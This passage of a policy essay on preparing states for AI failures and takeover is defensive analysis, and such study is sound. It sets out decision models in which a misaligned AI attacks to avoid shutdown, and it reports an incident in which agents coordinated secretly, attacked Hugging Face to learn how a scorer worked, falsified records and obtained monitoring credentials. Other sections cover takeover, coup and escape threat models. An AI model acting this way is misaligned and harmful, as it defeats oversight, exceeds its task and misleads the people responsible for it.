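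For deterrence to work, the system would have to believe that people would notice its attempt, that they would order a shutdown despite the harm, and that the shutdown would probably succeed. It would also have to expect a better outcome from behaving well. Gruetzemacher says much less about this last belief, and it may be the hardest to create.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows why it matters. In his model, a misaligned AI system earns one unit of reward in each period while it runs, and values each period at 99 percent of the one before. While it cooperates, people have a 1 percent chance per period of shutting it down for good. Its expected reward from cooperating is

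1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

If the AI system takes over, it gives up the current period's reward and then collects a stream worth 99 with no further risk. It gains from taking over if its other losses from doing so are less than about 49. If the chance of shutdown rises to 5 percent per period, cooperating is worth only about 17, so the system would accept losses of up to 82 to escape. The more likely people are to shut down a system that is behaving well, the more it gains by acting first.

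A lower threshold for shutdown complicates the deterrence claim because it produces more false alarms, which lead to the shutdown of systems that have done nothing wrong. Gruetzemacher himself notes that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take significant risks.

However, Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which rules out deterrence. Suppose instead that a takeover can fail, and that a system that fails is switched off and gets nothing. If an attempt lowers the system's payoff by one unit, the system gains from trying only when its chance of success, multiplied by 99, exceeds the value of cooperating plus one. With a 1 percent risk of shutdown per period, its chance of success must be at least 52 percent, while with a 5 percent risk, 18 percent is enough.

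Preparation could deter AI systems from attempting a takeover if it makes success much less likely and well-behaved systems run little risk of being shut down. It could instead provoke an attempt if it mainly makes people more willing to shut systems down. Temporary shutdowns would be less provocative than permanent ones, since a system that expects to run again after a false alarm loses little by accepting the shutdown.

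The two sides might also misjudge each other. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies theories of why states fight to conflict between people and AI with broadly human abilities. He argues that information failures are especially likely, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and people cannot see how the systems reason. Commitment problems, in which neither side can rely on the other's promises, would also make a settlement harder. For example, a government could easily break a promise never to switch off a cooperative system.

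Reserves can deter an AI system only if it knows about them, but Finland hides its warehouses so that an enemy cannot attack them. A government could publish how long its supplies would last without saying where they are, as Finland and Switzerland already do for fuel. But nobody knows whether a real AI system would weigh its options the way it does in these models. Deterrence is therefore too uncertain to be a main reason for building up reserves, though food and generators would make a shutdown more bearable whatever the system believed.

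## How does an AI takeover differ from an invasion?

An AI takeover is a loss of control in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting power over a state or humanity. Total defense countries prepared for an enemy army crossing their border. Some of their preparations would help just as much against AI, but others depend on features of an invasion that a takeover would lack.

### An adversary that is already inside

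In February 2022 Ukrainians knew who was attacking them, and Russian troops had been gathering at the border for months. A misaligned AI system would have no territory, so territorial brigades would have no front line to hold. The system might run in the same data centers as the software that hospitals use. It would probably have been given access deliberately, since companies and ministries let AI systems into their networks to do useful work.

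The difference is partly one of degree, because human enemies can also get inside a country's systems. The hackers who cut off Ukrainian electricity in 2015 had spent months in the distributors' networks. But a power company can remove a hacker and keep operating. If the intruder is the AI system that balances the grid, removing it also stops the balancing, unless people can take over.

### How OpenAI missed its own agents

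The best evidence on how people might notice such an adversary comes from an incident in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

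METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They had found a way to cheat but assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

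The dates below come from METR, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to the agents but let the evaluation continue |
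| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident; the repairs wipe the board |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack a week after the victim had ended it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

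OpenAI's sensors worked, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or realize what the communication between agents meant, even though colleagues had seen the board in May. Finland's Government Situation Centre might also have missed this, because it relies on reports of serious disruptions, and the agents had not visibly disrupted anything until the outage on July 4.

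A later system could be harder to catch. About 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. These falsifications were small tests meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out larger ones. It also had far too much material to read, so it relied heavily on AI for the analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had taken part in the attack. Axios reports that the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors. A defender can see that a radar station has been destroyed because the screen goes blank, but an intruder with sensor credentials might leave the monitoring looking normal.

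### How far this was from a takeover

The agents were working toward a passing score and gained no power over any government. They could not keep themselves running. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, including those of all the central coordinators METR had identified, and the attack soon faded. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was nevertheless alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to a full takeover. This is a personal impression with no defined scale, but she does describe how a takeover could happen. Agents would first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do by about February 2027. They would draw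 newer, more capable models into it and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control how it developed future systems. By then governments and armies might depend completely on those systems, which would allow the agents to seize power by force.

Civil preparedness could do nothing about the early steps, which take place inside a company, but it matters at the last step. A state that could still supply food, run its hospitals and command its army without the company's systems would be much harder to seize in this way, and could switch them off with less disruption if it discovered the operation.

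### Speed, allies and bargaining

Measures that begin with a warning may start too late in an AI takeover. The agents needed less than three days to go from the first message on their new board to running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Swedish property owners get 48 hours to prepare a shelter, and Swiss owners get five days. A physical takeover would presumably be slower, because robots and factories take time to build. The agents had also been leaving each other messages since May, so people had almost two months to act. An invasion can involve a similarly long build-up, but it is easier to detect because satellites can photograph tanks.

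Allies could probably help less than they have helped Ukraine. Foreign partners could send transformers to Ukraine because their own grids were not being bombed. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), by the retired US Special Forces officer George Franco, points out that American disaster relief sends crews from unaffected regions to the stricken one. An AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once and leave few crews to send. Countries that use the same models could also be hit together, which would leave them less able to help each other. But an AI takeover would threaten rival governments too, so a country might get help from states that would stay out of an ordinary war.

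An invader has a government that can sign a ceasefire and order its troops to obey it. It is unclear who could do this for a large group of AI agents. In July one agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, so the group had leaders of a sort. But OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a peer had ignored its requests to pause. A deal with one agent might not bind the rest, and each side would also have difficulty trusting the other's promises.

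Some AI systems might be easier to satisfy than an invader. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board during the incident, and that agents rarely gave up. If the agents had been able to report a task as impossible without penalty, or had known how the scorer really worked, many might never have looked for a way into Hugging Face. Such small concessions would not have turned back the Russian army, and they would not work on an AI system that wanted power for its own sake.

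Wearing down an AI system would also differ from wearing down an occupier. An occupier loses soldiers and money, and usually needs the local population to keep working. An AI system does not tire, but it needs electricity, chips and, for now, people to maintain both. Those people could refuse to work for it if their own food and heating did not depend on the system. Their refusal would have less effect as robots took over the maintenance.

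### If nobody survives to use the reserves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not think an AI takeover would resemble a war between rough equals. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses every person at almost every mental task. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes them as likening people's chances against it to those of an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. The book's online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says the most likely outcome is that an AI consumes the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity in the process. *The Problem*, published by MIRI, the institute Soares heads, adds that such a system would treat being shut down as an obstacle to its goals, and that people would have little chance to learn from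 a failed first attempt at controlling it.

If a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, a grain reserve is worthless. Preparing could even do harm by making people feel safe enough to keep building the technology. Stocks also cover only the needs that planners already know about. In the book's scenario, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes it, an AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to the AI for cures. Switzerland's compulsory stocks include strong painkillers, but these would not cure the cancers.

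In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater draw on security engineering to argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Defenders could use those limits to delay an attack, increase the resources it requires and raise the chance of detecting it. They present this as an untested hypothesis and do not promise a perfect defense.

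One example is the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a list of truly random digits as its key. To send the digit 7 with the key digit 5, the sender adds them and transmits only the last digit of 12, which is 2. Somebody who intercepts the 2 learns nothing about the message, however intelligent they are, because each of the ten possible messages fits one of the ten equally likely keys. The two sides must share the key beforehand and never reuse it. The cipher does not stop anyone from stealing the key or tricking the person who holds it.

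To make tricking people harder, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest requiring several people to approve an action. Suppose an AI system has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one official to release fuel, and a release needs three officials who decide independently. It succeeds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. But if it tries this at 100 depots, the chance that at least one of them gives in is

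1 − 0.973<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.94, or 94 percent.

The rule would therefore protect the country mainly through the refusals, if officials could warn the other depots. It would protect much less if the same argument persuaded all three officials, which would be a common-cause failure in people.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that people have already beaten many of the safeguards the report recommends. The Stuxnet malware, for instance, crossed an air gap, the physical separation between a secure computer and the internet. The commentary also argues that RAND's approach works only if AI improves slowly enough for engineers to keep testing and replacing their defenses, and that cryptography would not stop weapons based on new science.

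Another problem with the argument from limits is that a limit protects people only if it lies below what an AI system would need to kill them, and many physical limits are far above that. In a separate Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a RAND project that set out to show that AI could not conclusively threaten human extinction. His team ruled out nuclear weapons as a means of extinction but found that engineered pathogens, or the mass production of very potent greenhouse gases, might cause it. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, get people to help it while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed.

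Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If the survivors were spread evenly, about 560 of them would be in Finland. Isolated communities with stored food would be more likely to survive, so reserves could greatly affect whether humanity survived. But 560 people could not run Finland's power grid, so the country would have lost its capacity to recover as a state.

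The two sides differ mostly in their assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on AI quickly turning intelligence into physical power and no longer needing people before anyone can stop it. It also depends on other AI systems failing to defend humanity effectively. Kraus doubts all of this, and finds it implausible that intelligence agencies in the book's story keep blaming human hackers for the AI's cyberattacks. That looks slightly more plausible now that OpenAI did not recognize an attack by its own agents until July 20. The RAND researchers' argument depends on defenders building the right safeguards in time and on the officials who operate them holding firm. Sweden's first seven years of rebuilding its total defense are not encouraging on that point.

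Neither set of assumptions has enough support to determine what a government should store. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene aggressively. Anyone who accepts that figure should focus mostly on stopping superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose to do by treaty. But Finland's supply levy costs about €12 per resident a year, which is cheap even if it helps only in cases where humanity survives. Those cases may still be serious, because AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that systems with roughly human abilities could win by outnumbering people and acquiring more resources. Such systems could also run short of power or make mistakes, and reserves would give people time to exploit this.

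### When nothing happens that anyone could call an attack

Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, a danger that involves no battle. As Chin and colleagues summarize it, incentives within the economy, culture and the state could cause each to drift away from what people want, until people could no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. A bank might let AI decide on loans because it was cheaper, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because it was faster. Both could defend the decision, and their customers and voters might well be pleased.

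Total defense offers no good response to a gradual loss of control because its strongest powers depend on a formal declaration. Finland requires a state of emergency and Sweden a heightened state of alert, and no minister would declare either just because a bank had automated its lending. If such automation spread, a country would still have its stocks and shelters, but it would lack people who knew how to do the work and, eventually, officials who were used to making decisions themselves.

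Regular exercises might slow the loss of skills as well as reveal it. If a waterworks ran one day a year without AI, its managers would find out how many people could still operate the pumps. Kulveit and co-authors recommend estimating how far people have been disempowered, and an exercise would be a crude way to do this. It would have to include the difficult parts of the job, and staff would need to know they could report a bad result without being punished.

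Legal duties are less certain to help. The Swiss kept building shelters because the law required it, although many filters wore out. In Sweden, most of the laws stayed in force after the country had lost the ability to carry them out. A duty would probably have to name the posts that people must fill and the tasks they must practice, and be backed by enough inspections and funding. It would also become harder to defend as AI improved, because having people do these tasks would look more expensive and less effective by comparison each year. A parliament that relied on AI for budget advice might not hear the best case for keeping the duty.

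Nobody has tested whether such measures slow disempowerment, and even if they do, they address only part of it. Chin and colleagues cite Bales's (2024) distinction between incapacitation, in which AI undermines people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Exercises work against incapacitation in the services they cover. A town that can run its own waterworks keeps some bargaining power, but it may still have no say in what the national economy produces or what its children read.

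### Where reserves would matter

Stix and colleagues sort loss of control by how severe it is and how hard it is to interrupt. The mildest kind, "deviation," causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, though this may require great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in extinction. Stix and colleagues leave out gradual disempowerment because it is so uncertain.

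These classes describe outcomes, and reserves may help determine which outcome occurs. A government that cannot feed people during a shutdown could make a bounded loss of control worse by delaying the shutdown. The table below therefore sorts scenarios by what reserves could change. The sorting is a judgment based on the arguments above and does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

| Scenario | Effect of reserves | Why |
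|---|---|---|
| AI services fail by accident across several sectors | Could decide the outcome | People must do the work until engineers repair or replace the systems |
| A hostile system is still confined to data centers that governments can reach | Could decide the outcome | Leaders can order a shutdown and keep it going |
| Agents control an AI company, but the state can work without its products | Could decide the outcome | The government can cut the company off once it notices |
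| A hostile system has spread worldwide, and containment lasts for years | Reduce suffering | Stocks cover months, so people also need to produce food and medicine without the networks |
| AI systems hold power over a state but leave people alive | Reduce suffering | Food and clinics help residents but do not restore their authority |
| A small incident, such as the one in July 2026 | Would not matter | Security staff can end it while everything else keeps running |
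| A superintelligence kills everyone | Would not matter | No one is left to use them |
| People lose influence gradually, without exercises | Would not matter | Nobody has both the skills and the authority to use them |

An engineered pandemic spans more than one row, because reserves might enable some communities to survive, reduce suffering in others and do nothing for most people.

A scenario can also move down the table if a hostile system spreads before officials isolate it. Food stocks that would have made an early shutdown bearable would then mainly keep people alive while others looked for a way to regain control.

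## Could an autocracy run by AI keep an independent human capacity?

Under total defense, as Pursiainen puts it, security depends on the active participation of companies, associations and citizens. The state therefore has to train, equip and inform people who could later refuse to help it or use what they have learned against it. Swiss soldiers, for example, keep their rifles at home, and Swedish municipalities have their own duties in war.

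An elected government can usually tolerate that risk, but a ruler who fears a coup has good reason to avoid it. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes how such rulers promote officers for loyalty, limit realistic training, keep command at the top and discourage units from talking to one another. These practices make a coup harder to organize, but they also make the army worse at fighting. The rulers accept this because they fear their own officers more than any foreign enemy. The same practices would leave a country poorly prepared to work without AI, because that requires people who have practiced doing so, can reach each other and can make decisions without asking permission.

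### A one-party state that armed its factories

Yugoslavia, a one-party state, did the opposite for two decades. When the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslav leaders concluded that a small country's regular army could not stop a surprise attack by a great power. Under a 1969 defense law, the federal army would briefly delay an invader, and the population would then fight a long guerrilla war.

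A new force, the Territorial Defense, was to do much of the guerrilla fighting. More than 2,000 communes, factories and other enterprises formed units, mostly of lightly armed infantry who would fight near home and keep local production going. Between one and three million people could have served in wartime. The republics and municipalities organized and paid for these units. *Manevrska struktura Narodne zaščite med strateškim konceptom in taktično realizacijo* (Svete, 2012) describes them as, in effect, municipal armies.

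The Communists had come to power through a partisan war, so the idea was familiar to them. They also had a safeguard, because the party had its own organization inside the army and ran the governments that paid for the Territorial Defense. It could risk spreading weapons around the country as long as it controlled the people who held them.

That trust had limits. After an uprising by Kosovo Albanians in 1981, the army disbanded Kosovo's mostly Albanian Territorial Defense and dismissed 80 to 90 percent of its members. In 1987 the generals put the republics' territorial staffs under regional army commands. They also made heavy but uneven cuts to the force, which in 1988 shrank by 42 percent in the mainly Muslim district around Sarajevo but by only 16 percent around mainly Serb Banja Luka.

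### The order to hand over the weapons

The party broke apart in January 1990, when the Slovene and Croatian delegations walked out of its congress. That spring, parties that wanted more independence from Belgrade won elections in both republics. On 15 May, the day before Slovenia's new government took office, the Territorial Defense command there ordered its units to move their weapons into federal army barracks. Šteiner (2026), in *The Manoeuvre Structure of National Protection and the Beginnings of Resistance*, calls the transfer only partly successful.

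The Slovene commander, who was loyal to the federal army, called the order a technical security measure. Many municipalities refused to carry it out. In the small town of Slovenske Konjice, 27 territorial officers and their friends signed a declaration that the weapons must not leave under any circumstances. After three days Slovenia's president forbade further transfers.

By then most of the weapons had gone, though accounts differ on how many. According to *Clandestine Blue Network*, a study of the Slovenian police's part in these events, about 16 percent stayed, or some 15,000 infantry weapons. The CIA's *Yugoslavia* (1991), an intelligence assessment from that March, reports that Slovene defense officials said they had lost only half. Those officials were expecting an attack and had reason to look well armed, so the 16 percent figure is more believable.

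The federal army had taken most of the weapons stocks, but Slovenia still had people trained in total defense. Svete thinks the system had militarized Yugoslav society to an extreme degree but had also given many people the knowledge they used to protect Slovenia's move to independence. Some officers replaced their confiscated weapons at hunting shops. In the southeast, organizers planned units of hunters and picked secret places to store arms. According to STA's *Thirtieth anniversary of precursor of the Slovenian army marked*, the arms and staff of the units that had refused the order became the core of a covert force.

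Over the summer the ministers of defense and the interior turned these groups into a secret command. Their legal cover was National Protection, a minor guard service for workplaces and neighborhoods that Yugoslav law left to the republics. Organizers recruited people they knew personally and passed messages by word of mouth. A member often knew only his immediate superior. By the end of September the network had 13 regional and 62 municipal headquarters, with plans to call up about 21,000 territorial soldiers and 10,000 police, including reserves. On 28 September, Slovenia's assembly amended the constitution to put the Territorial Defense under the republic's control, and within days the secret command handed over to a new, lawful one.

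Secrecy had drawbacks. Svete finds that the republic's president did not formally learn of the network until mid-September, and police organizers in the southeast worried that if too many armed groups formed, they would be the greatest danger to one another. A society trying to recover from an AI failure could have the same problem if every town improvised its own command.

### Ten days in 1991

Slovenia declared independence on 25 June 1991. Two days later, federal columns set out to take its border crossings and main airport. Territorial units and police blocked roads with trucks, surrounded barracks and captured badly needed weapons from arms depots. Slovenes serving in the federal army deserted or changed sides. The fighting killed 45 federal soldiers and 19 people on the Slovenian side. The federal army withdrew after ten days, which the US State Department describes as effectively confirming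 Slovenia's separation.

Historians cited in The Slovenia Times' *Independence War success a result of multiple factors* credit good preparation, suitable tactics, morale, home ground and local support. Slovenia's opponent also did not much want to win. Borisav Jović, Serbia's member of the federal presidency, wrote in his diary in March 1990 that Yugoslavia could do without Slovenia, and Serbia's president agreed. The defense minister chose a show of force over an all-out attack. Slovenia's experience is therefore good evidence that a dispersed capacity can survive an attempt by the center to take it away, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the center were determined.

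In Croatia the 1990 roundup had been far more thorough. The CIA judged that it effectively disarmed a territorial force of 200,000. Croatia built a new force of at least 40,000 around its police and bought rifles from Hungary and elsewhere, but its war lasted until 1995. The missing weapons can't alone explain that difference, because Croatia also had a large Serb minority and Serbian leaders wanted part of its territory.

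The same dispersal helped arm the sides in Yugoslavia's breakup, though it did not make anyone want to secede. In the CIA's words, Yugoslav strategy had "equipped the entire society for war and created two potential contenders." Territorial Defense units became the beginnings of several new armies, some of which fought each other. Arms also came from elsewhere. *Civil War*, a chapter in a history of Yugoslav federalism, records that sophisticated federal army weapons went to Serb militias in Croatia and that foreign dealers supplied several sides.

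Most of what a country needs to work without AI is less dangerous than rifles. The ability to run its own waterworks, for example, doesn't let a town attack its neighbor. It does let the town ignore the capital for longer, though, and an insecure ruler may object to that almost as much as to weapons.

### What China has in store

Autocracies can build very large material reserves. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that China holds about half of the world's wheat stocks and an even larger share of the world's corn stocks. In 2021 a Chinese reserves official said the country's wheat alone would meet demand for a year and a half, about twice as long as Finland's grain reserve would last. A government that does not have to win elections can also pay for such stocks for decades without defending the cost.

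China has a militia too, with millions of members. By law it is part of the armed forces, and local offices run it under both the army and the Communist Party. Members help in floods and other disasters, but the authorities generally keep their weapons in guarded armories. The party has had reason to be careful, because in 1976 radical leaders in Shanghai armed the city's militia in case of a struggle over who would succeed Mao Zedong. When their allies in Beijing were arrested that October, the Shanghai leaders planned an uprising but gave it up. The army then tightened its hold on the militia.

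Of the four parts of independent human capacity, China clearly has the stocks, and for now it has plenty of skilled people. Its communications are less certain. The state can reach almost everybody, but it restricts people's ability to organize among themselves, and the main channels all run through systems it supervises.

In an autocracy, authority to act is probably the scarcest part of an independent human capacity. In January 2020, the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that local officials needed authorization to release information about the Covid-19 outbreak. A Swiss canton could have warned its residents without asking the federal government.

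People in an autocracy can improvise too. Neighborhood committees got food to millions of people during Wuhan's lockdown, and residents of Shanghai apartment blocks organized bulk orders when official deliveries fell short in 2022. An autocracy may even respond better than a democracy while its central government works, since it can order a shutdown or move thousands of workers overnight. It would be vulnerable if the central government depended on an AI system that people could no longer control, because officials would be waiting for instructions from the part of the state that had failed.

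### When a ruler no longer needs people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to carry out his orders, clerks to run his ministries, and workers to produce what the state needs, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hard-liners who had seized power in Moscow wanted to take the Russian parliament building, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm it, and the coup collapsed.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader can replace people who might refuse orders with systems built to be loyal to him alone. He no longer has to persuade a general or keep the police on his side. The paper focuses mainly on AI that does what the leader wants.

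Suppose it then stops doing so. The ruler's former officers have been dismissed or are years out of practice. Nobody has a list of them, because he did not want them organized, and no law lets a provincial governor or a retired colonel take charge. He may have warehouses full of grain but nobody with the authority to open them. The systems would not need to defeat an army, because he has already disbanded it. They might not need to rebel openly either. If they also write his daily reports, he could keep giving orders for some time without noticing that his orders no longer had any effect.

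This argument is a forecast, because no government has yet automated its police and army. It also assumes that the systems are good enough to replace people but not reliable enough to trust. If they kept obeying the ruler, he would never need the people he dismissed. The danger to his subjects would then come from him rather than from a loss of control over AI, and it would be the greater danger if he was cruel.

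### Would he keep a human fallback?

A ruler who understood this danger would have a selfish reason to keep some people in reserve, since an AI takeover would cost him his power too. Whether he did so would depend on which threat he feared more. Let *a* be the yearly chance that his AI systems stop obeying, *r* the chance that a human reserve could then restore his control, and *h* the yearly chance that the reserve itself overthrows him. If he cares only about staying in power, and leaving aside what the reserve costs, it is worth keeping when

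*a* × *r* > *h*.

To illustrate with invented figures, if the AI systems have a 3 percent chance of disobeying the autocrat each year and the reserve would succeed half the time, the reserve lowers his annual risk by 1.5 percentage points. He would keep it if it added a 1 percent annual risk of a coup, but disband it if it added 2 percent.

The autocrat's subjects would weigh the risks differently. A coup would end his rule but may leave them no worse off, while they could lose everything in an AI takeover. They might want the reserve even if it carried a 10 percent risk of a coup. The autocrat is also likely to misjudge the two risks, because many generals have overthrown their rulers but no AI system has yet done so.

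He might look for a cheaper fallback, such as a few trusted officers who can switch the systems off. But anyone who can switch off an automated police force can also disarm the ruler. Suppose five officers hold keys. Each has a 5 percent chance of joining a plot, and in a real emergency each has an 80 percent chance of being reachable and willing to act. If they all decide independently, the rule for using the keys makes a great difference:

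| Keys needed | Chance that plotters can use the switch | Chance that it works in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 23% | Almost 100% |
| Any three of five | 0.1% | 94% |
| All five | Almost 0% | 33% |

A ruler could adopt the three-of-five rule immediately, but the table makes it look like a better compromise than it is, because it assumes that officers become disloyal independently. Plotters recruit each other, so three disloyal officers are much more likely than the table indicates. A ruler could stop the officers from meeting, as Talmadge's rulers do, but then three officers who cannot find each other would also be unable to use their keys in an emergency.

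An off switch also would not keep the hospitals or the food supply running after it was used. A ruler would much more easily tolerate a guard unit with an off switch than a population that could manage without him.

An automated autocracy might therefore be able to keep some human capacity. Yugoslavia's leaders armed their own population because they feared a Soviet invasion more than they feared the people, and because they had a party to control the armed units. A ruler who feared his AI systems more than his people might do something similar. He would still need a human organization he trusted to supervise the reserve, but such an organization would be one of the first things he was tempted to automate.

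### Refusing to cooperate

People without weapons or reserves can still withhold their work. Civilian-based defense is a plan to defend a country this way. The American scholar Gene Sharp, its best-known advocate, wanted whole populations to train for strikes, boycotts and disobedience, so that neither an invader nor a usurper could govern. Officials would ignore illegal orders, and railway workers would stop the trains.

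Something close to this has happened before. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers held a general strike, many civil servants refused to serve him, and he gave up within days. But such cases were improvised. Sharp himself concluded that no country had ever tried civilian-based defense with a plan prepared beforehand, and no country has since made it a main part of its security policy, though Sweden showed some interest.

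The method works because rulers need things from the people they rule, and its advocates have long known that it is weaker when rulers don't. Michael Randle, a British writer on civil resistance, considered an invader who wants only a military outpost in a remote area. The invader might hardly meet the inhabitants, so their refusal to cooperate would achieve little unless the outpost relied on them for supplies. An autocrat with an automated state could need almost as little from the people in his own capital.

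If people do all of a country's essential work, a strike by 80 percent of them stops 80 percent of it. If AI systems do 90 percent of the work, a strike by 80 percent of the remaining workers stops only 8 percent, and the ruler can wait for the strikers to get hungry. Rulers with large oil revenues already depend less on their residents than other rulers do, but they still need people to guard the wells.

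The people who maintain the power supply could still refuse to work, as they could in an AI takeover. But a few thousand technicians are easier to bribe, watch or threaten than a whole workforce.

Food stocks also affect this contest, depending on who holds them. A week's supplies in every home would help strikers hold out, but the ruler could withhold the same food if it were kept in state warehouses.

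### Democracies can automate too

The argument from automation does not require a dictator at the start. An elected government could replace police officers with AI because it was short of recruits, or soldiers with AI drones because the drones were cheaper and voters did not want casualties. Each decision might be popular, but the next leader would inherit a state with few people left to refuse an unlawful order. Davidson and his co-authors include heads of government in established democracies among those they think might use AI to take power.

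Democracies have one advantage in keeping an independent human capacity, which is that their leaders don't need to fear it. Finland's government can train and equip volunteer fire brigades without worrying that they will turn against it, and a Swedish minister doesn't lose power because a municipality can run its own water supply. For a democracy, the main obstacle to keeping people in these jobs is the cost. Sweden closed most of its civil defense to save money, not because its leaders feared the population.

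A parliament could set a minimum number of people in the police, the army and the services that keep towns running, and protect their right to refuse illegal orders. It would have to do so while people still did most of this work, because after that a leader who wanted to ignore the law would need very few others to cooperate.

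## What has been proposed for AI failures, and what would a working scheme need?

Several proposals published in 2025 and 2026 could give a government a starting point for preparing its towns to manage without AI. Some explicitly borrow from civil defense. The proposals address different dangers, and a plan against hackers may do little about an AI system that nobody controls.

### Fallbacks for accidents

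Jackson is mainly concerned with AI accidents, and he models his proposal on American civil defense in the Cold War and the precautions that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. He proposes measures at every level. A household that lets an AI agent manage its money should keep a second account that the agent cannot reach, so the household can still pay its bills if the agent empties the first. A company should cap how many orders an agent can place in an hour, in case it orders thousands of a part instead of one. Infrastructure operators should keep older or manual methods available, even though these cost money to maintain alongside automation.

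His advice to state and local governments is the most useful for a town. Emergency managers usually know which local factories hold dangerous chemicals, and Jackson wants them to learn where companies use AI that could harm people outside and to check their own legal powers in advance. Firefighters are clearly allowed to cut power to a burning building, but cutting power to a data center because an AI agent there is disrupting the grid would be much more complicated. They might not know which machines to switch off, since many customers share one data center. Jackson therefore wants operators to be able to stop one customer's system and leave the rest running.

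Jackson justifies the expense of fallbacks as a way for countries to compete. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings each of two countries benefits worth 100 a year. If accidents cost the first country 102, it loses 2 a year. If the second country's fallbacks cut that cost by 5 percent, to 96.9, it gains 3.1. This argument might persuade a finance minister who dismisses the idea of an AI takeover, but nobody has measured how much fallbacks would save. Jackson also recognizes that companies might not pay for them, because a careless firm's AI can still harm a careful firm. He deliberately leaves out extreme cases such as human extinction.

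### Defenses against attackers

George Franco, writing in Small Wars Journal in September 2026, worries mainly about people who use AI for cyberattacks. He recommends that the United States learn from Sweden and Taiwan by building local stockpiles, training volunteers and preparing hospitals to treat mass casualties while their computers are impaired. In 2021 a ransomware attack disrupted the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. Franco thinks a key lapse may have been failing to plan for shutting down and restarting by hand. His remedy is PACE, a military practice in which soldiers have a primary method for each essential task, then an alternate, a contingency and an emergency method.

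In *Civil Defense in the 21st Century*, Thomas, Shelton and colleagues (2026) also call for an American total defense plan, but mainly to prepare for attack by hostile states. They recommend storing 14 days of supplies because they consider the usual 72 hours inadequate. They also point out that many households depend on electronic payments for wages and shopping, so if those payments failed, people could have money in the bank but be unable to buy food. American emergency managers rarely practice for long outages and have no authority to command most of the private companies they would need.

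Estonia's proposal is the most precise about what to save first. It comes from Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a white paper by officials, engineers, bankers and a professor. The Estonian justice and digital ministry presents it as a contribution to debate, so it is not yet law. The paper divides the country's digital systems into three tiers:

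| Tier | Examples | Tolerable outage |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Population register, emergency lines, control of power and water, core payments | Minutes |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, transport, most health care | Hours to days |
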